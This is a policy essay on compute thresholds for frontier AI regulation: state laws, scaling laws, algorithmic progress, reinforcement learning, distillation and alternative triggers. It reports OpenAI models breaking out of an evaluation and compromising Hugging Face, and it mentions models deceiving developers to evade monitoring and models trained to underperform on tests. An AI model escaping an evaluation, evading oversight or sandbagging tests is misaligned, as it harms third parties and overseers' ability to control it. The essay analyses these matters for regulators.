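Any developer that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using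 their models internally. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows a dedicated reporting channel for these summaries.

A California Assembly committee added the revenue condition late, setting it at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September 2025 the figure had risen to $500 million, according to an Assembly analysis. Lawmakers had also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, so changing the threshold takes a new law. In Europe, the Commission can change the EU's threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

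California expected the definition to need revision. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report annually on whether the definitions need updating. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites DeepSeek's models as an example of what the threshold misses. US government testing found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

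A fixed threshold can also change how companies behave. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports critics' worry that developers will stay just under 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. Heim and Koessler think evasion is limited because using less compute generally makes a model less capable. That argument is weaker for a developer that can make up for the lost compute with better methods.

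New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with conditions based on training costs. That version also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The amended law uses California's $500 million revenue condition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers.

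Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

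In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an evaluation and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

That does not necessarily mean the models were below 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 also has a demanding definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

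- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

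A break-in that hurt no one and caused limited damage could fall outside all four, however much compute the developer had used.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said after the incident that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill had the same 10²⁶ threshold but defined an incident more broadly, including cases where a model acted autonomously in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Wiener's complaint therefore supports widening the definition of an incident more than it supports lowering the compute threshold.

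Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. California's Attorney General opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company. Governor Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which led to a November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

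The press release for that report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends wider incident reporting, baseline state standards for all AI companies, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. It does not mention the 10²⁶ threshold or explain why the July incident went unreported under SB 53.

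Wider incident reporting would help with cases like the Hugging Face break-in only if it covered the models involved. If the duty still applied only to frontier models as SB 53 defines them, the law would not require anyone to report a similar break-in by a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Standards for all AI companies would avoid that problem, but legislators would still have to decide how much testing to require of small developers.

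### Should the line be 10²⁵?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed covering large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The change would affect even companies that SB 53 already covers. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, but it has to publish transparency reports only for the models that are above it. According to an Anthropic co-founder, this leaves out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Epoch AI lists 33 models above the proposed threshold and two above the current one.

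David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replies that the lower threshold would reach startups far below the frontier. On compute alone, his objection is reasonable. Grok 4 used about 50 times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At DeepSeek's rental price, a run at that threshold costs about $16 million, which many investor-backed startups could afford.

A revenue condition answers most of this objection. If the lower threshold applied only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, a startup earning $20 million could train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on new duties. But if affiliates' revenue counted toward the total, the threshold could still apply to a small company controlled by a much larger one.

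SB 53 applies its revenue condition only to the heavier duties. If legislators replaced 10²⁶ with 10²⁵ in the definition of a frontier model, startups with models above the new threshold would therefore have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever their revenue. Sacks's objection would then be correct, but only for the lighter duties. To limit the change to large developers, the law would need a separate 10²⁵ threshold for them and could keep 10²⁶ for everyone else.

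Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a company's resources. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has not yet sold anything would count as small, so the new rule would not cover its models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU has no revenue condition and would presume that those models pose systemic risk.

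## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

A compute threshold is only useful if models trained with more compute can generally do more. The best evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute increases.

The usual measure of error is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over every token in a text the model has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

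Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of training compute:

L ≈ (C₀ ÷ C)⁰·⁰⁵

L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude, provided the model's size suited the compute available.

Predicting ability from compute also assumes that the method and data stay the same. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind used about as much compute to train a model called Chinchilla as the company had used for its earlier Gopher, but they made Chinchilla a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had a lower loss and scored 67.5% on a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60%.

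Developers can sometimes forecast test scores as well. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta fitted one curve relating compute to a model's loss on the correct answers to a science exam, and another relating that loss to accuracy. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and only slightly underestimated the final score. But Meta was forecasting its own model, on a test it had chosen and with full knowledge of its methods, which are advantages that a regulator comparing several companies' models doesn't have.

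Loss is also a poor measure of any particular skill, because it is an average over all the text. Very few of the tokens in that text involve finding flaws in software, for example, so a model could get much better at that while its average loss barely changed. Test scores can also differ when the loss on the right answer is the same. A model that gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30% gets the mark if the best wrong answer has 25%, but not if that answer has 40%. How dangerous a model is depends on other factors too, including its safeguards and the tools its users connect to it.

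### Algorithmic progress

The standard historical estimate of how fast methods and data improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, then fitted scaling laws in which the same compute could achieve more each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

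At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take half as much in eight months and about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, which is an eighth of California's threshold and just above Europe's. The ends of the range put the two-year figure at 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods let more developers reach a given level of capability, but that developers with the most compute can use the same methods to stay ahead. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they will be 25 times as large in two years. If methods also become eight times as efficient in that time, those runs would be equivalent to using today's methods with 200 times the compute of today's largest runs.

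How useful a fixed compute threshold is depends on the risk. It can still pick out the models most likely to have abilities no one has seen before. It is much less useful against a specific dangerous skill, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because a model with that skill remains dangerous after better models appear. The better models may help with defence, but that takes time.

Later estimates of algorithmic progress differ, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's effect. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to under 100-fold, against the 22,000-fold that they attribute to Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023. A 100-fold gain over 11 years means that the compute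 needed for a given level of performance halves only every 20 months.

Much of the missing progress depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an older type of network, grows with the size of the training run. After allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, which means the compute needed for a given result halved about every ten months. A small developer may therefore have gained much less from better methods than the headline rate suggests.

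Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of loss in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They found faster progress than the earlier work did, but their results were broadly consistent with it. Benchmark scores can reflect improvements in post-training, which pretraining loss leaves out.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the company's pretraining losses and proposed using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times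 as fast.

More compute alone probably does not explain the change. If the exponent from 2020 applied to OpenAI's code, a fivefold increase in compute would cut a loss of 0.90 by only about 0.07. Unless compute grew much faster than fivefold, better methods or data would have to account for more than half of the recent annual fall. This estimate is rough because the exponent came from different text and OpenAI did not give compute figures alongside the losses. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis, and anyone working out a halving time for 2026 would need it.

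The acceleration is also somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

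OpenAI's models show how much that matters. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 got its lower loss from a pretraining run about ten times the previous scale, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, but it still scored 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet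 had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers also changed other parts of post-training between models, but it does show that a count limited to pretraining would miss a lot. A law that counts reinforcement learning, such as California's SB 53, would include the operations used in o3's extra training. However, adding them to the pretraining total assumes that an operation improves a model equally in either stage.

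The same amount of compute probably doesn't add the same capability at every stage of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes training stages as having different "compute-to-capability profiles" and treats reasoning training as the clearest example. The Oxford Martin article is much more critical of reinforcement learning's efficiency. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands of tokens and get back a single score. Both views could be right if the first rounds of reinforcement learning bring large gains with little compute and later rounds need far more.

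Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. But Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. For much of that period, OpenAI's pretraining loss was a poor guide to how quickly its models were improving.

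In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on pretraining scale just as companies were moving to reasoning at inference time. The suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" now looks weaker than that warning, because OpenAI's pretraining losses fell quickly in 2026.

Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations a model uses when it runs. At 2N operations per token, Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and nearly five billion such answers would be needed to match its pretraining compute. A user can therefore use far more compute than usual on one hard problem and still remain far below a training threshold.

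Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that repeated attempts or longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do something that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training. The hundredfold saving is illustrative, and the real figure would vary by task. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answers, for example by running a program the model has written. They help little if the model never produces a right answer, or if no one can tell which answer is right.

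### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has already used. A strong "teacher" model generates answers, often with its reasoning, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them instead of finding solutions by trial and error.

DeepSeek demonstrated this in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025). It made R1, a reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3's base model. It then used distillation, fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples prepared with R1's help. One of these models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on a US high-school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the same competition after distillation, but 47% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly instead.

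If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter student took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of V3's pretraining compute. The student's total training compute also includes its original pretraining, but not its teacher's training. Counting the operations used to write the examples, as the EU's recitals do for synthetic data, would add a similarly small amount.

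Distillation needs a teacher model that already has the ability, so it mostly spreads skills and is less useful for creating new ones. Duties on the teacher's developer may catch a dangerous skill when it first appears, but a threshold based on each model's own compute could leave out the student models that later acquire it.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that many took far less and that they included models that advanced the frontier.

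He gave no total for any model and did not name the exceptions. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute for a single training run, which leaves unclear whether it includes reinforcement learning, synthetic data or an earlier model that Anthropic built on. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

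Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best models need the most compute. If his count is comparable with Epoch AI's, Anthropic advanced the state of the art in 2026 with less than a fifth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

Outside estimators should probably lower their figures for Anthropic and widen their ranges for other companies that disclose nothing. Extending the industry's growth trend to each company, or inferring compute from benchmark scores, will overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient developer. McCandlish's statement does not refute the trend, since another company may have trained a model with much more compute. Anthropic also has an interest here, because it wants a lower threshold for large developers.

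### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broadest case against compute thresholds, before most of this evidence existed. She called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and argued that better data and training techniques let small models outperform large ones, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that vague rules for counting FLOP encourage evasion. She also noted that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

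Some of Hooker's evidence concerns the number of parameters, which can be a misleading stand-in for compute. She points out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model more than 22 times its size. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Falcon took only about five times as much compute, so the example still supports her argument, but less strongly than the sizes suggest. Llama 3 8B took nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that she uses in another comparison.

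Her second argument remains convincing. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. If developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss, a legislator has little basis for choosing an exact number of FLOP.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one set each year at a percentile of the compute used to train newly released models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would always cover the top few per cent, dangerous or not, and could drop a model with a dangerous skill once larger models came out. Developers would also find it harder to predict which rules would apply to them.

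### Possible substitutes

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sets out four kinds of threshold, based on properties of the developer, the cost of a model, the model's capabilities or its impact after release. It treats compute as the most attractive measure of cost but advises combining it with other metrics for most purposes. By default, it recommends matching the threshold to the aim of the policy. For example, a test of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities suits a rule about cyberattacks, while a count of commercial users suits one about widespread dependence on a model. It also says policymakers should be able to replace a metric, as well as change its value.

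| Trigger | Catches | Misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, before they start | Efficient methods, inference compute, a teacher's training | Stay just below the line or leave stages out of the count |
| Capability tests | Skills from any source, including distillation | Skills nobody tests for, and models not yet trained | Test weakly or train the model to do badly on the tests |
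| Pretraining loss | Better methods and data as well as more compute | Reinforcement learning, inference compute, distillation after pretraining | Alter the training or the test format to make the loss look worse |
| Company size or spending | All of a large developer's models, however efficient | Dangerous models from small companies | Split the business or move spending to a partner |

Capability tests would have put o3 ahead of GPT-4.5. But a test result can go out of date when someone finds a better prompt or connects new tools. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

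A threshold based on pretraining loss would catch a model like the efficient Claude models, which a compute threshold misses, if their efficiency came from better pretraining. But loss has worse problems than compute as a legal trigger. Each company measures loss on its own data, so Kaplan and Pachocki's curves can be compared in shape but not in level. A regulator could test models on a secret text and score them per character, to account for differences in how they split text into tokens. Developers could still train a model to do worse on that text without making it less useful.

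A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers that riskier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Anthropic's models practise in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to check the figures from within the companies.

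Rules that apply to companies don't require measuring each model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the largest developers as organisations, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Such a rule would cover Anthropic's models however much compute each one took to train, including models it kept for internal use. It would not cover a small company that distilled a dangerous skill from someone else's model.
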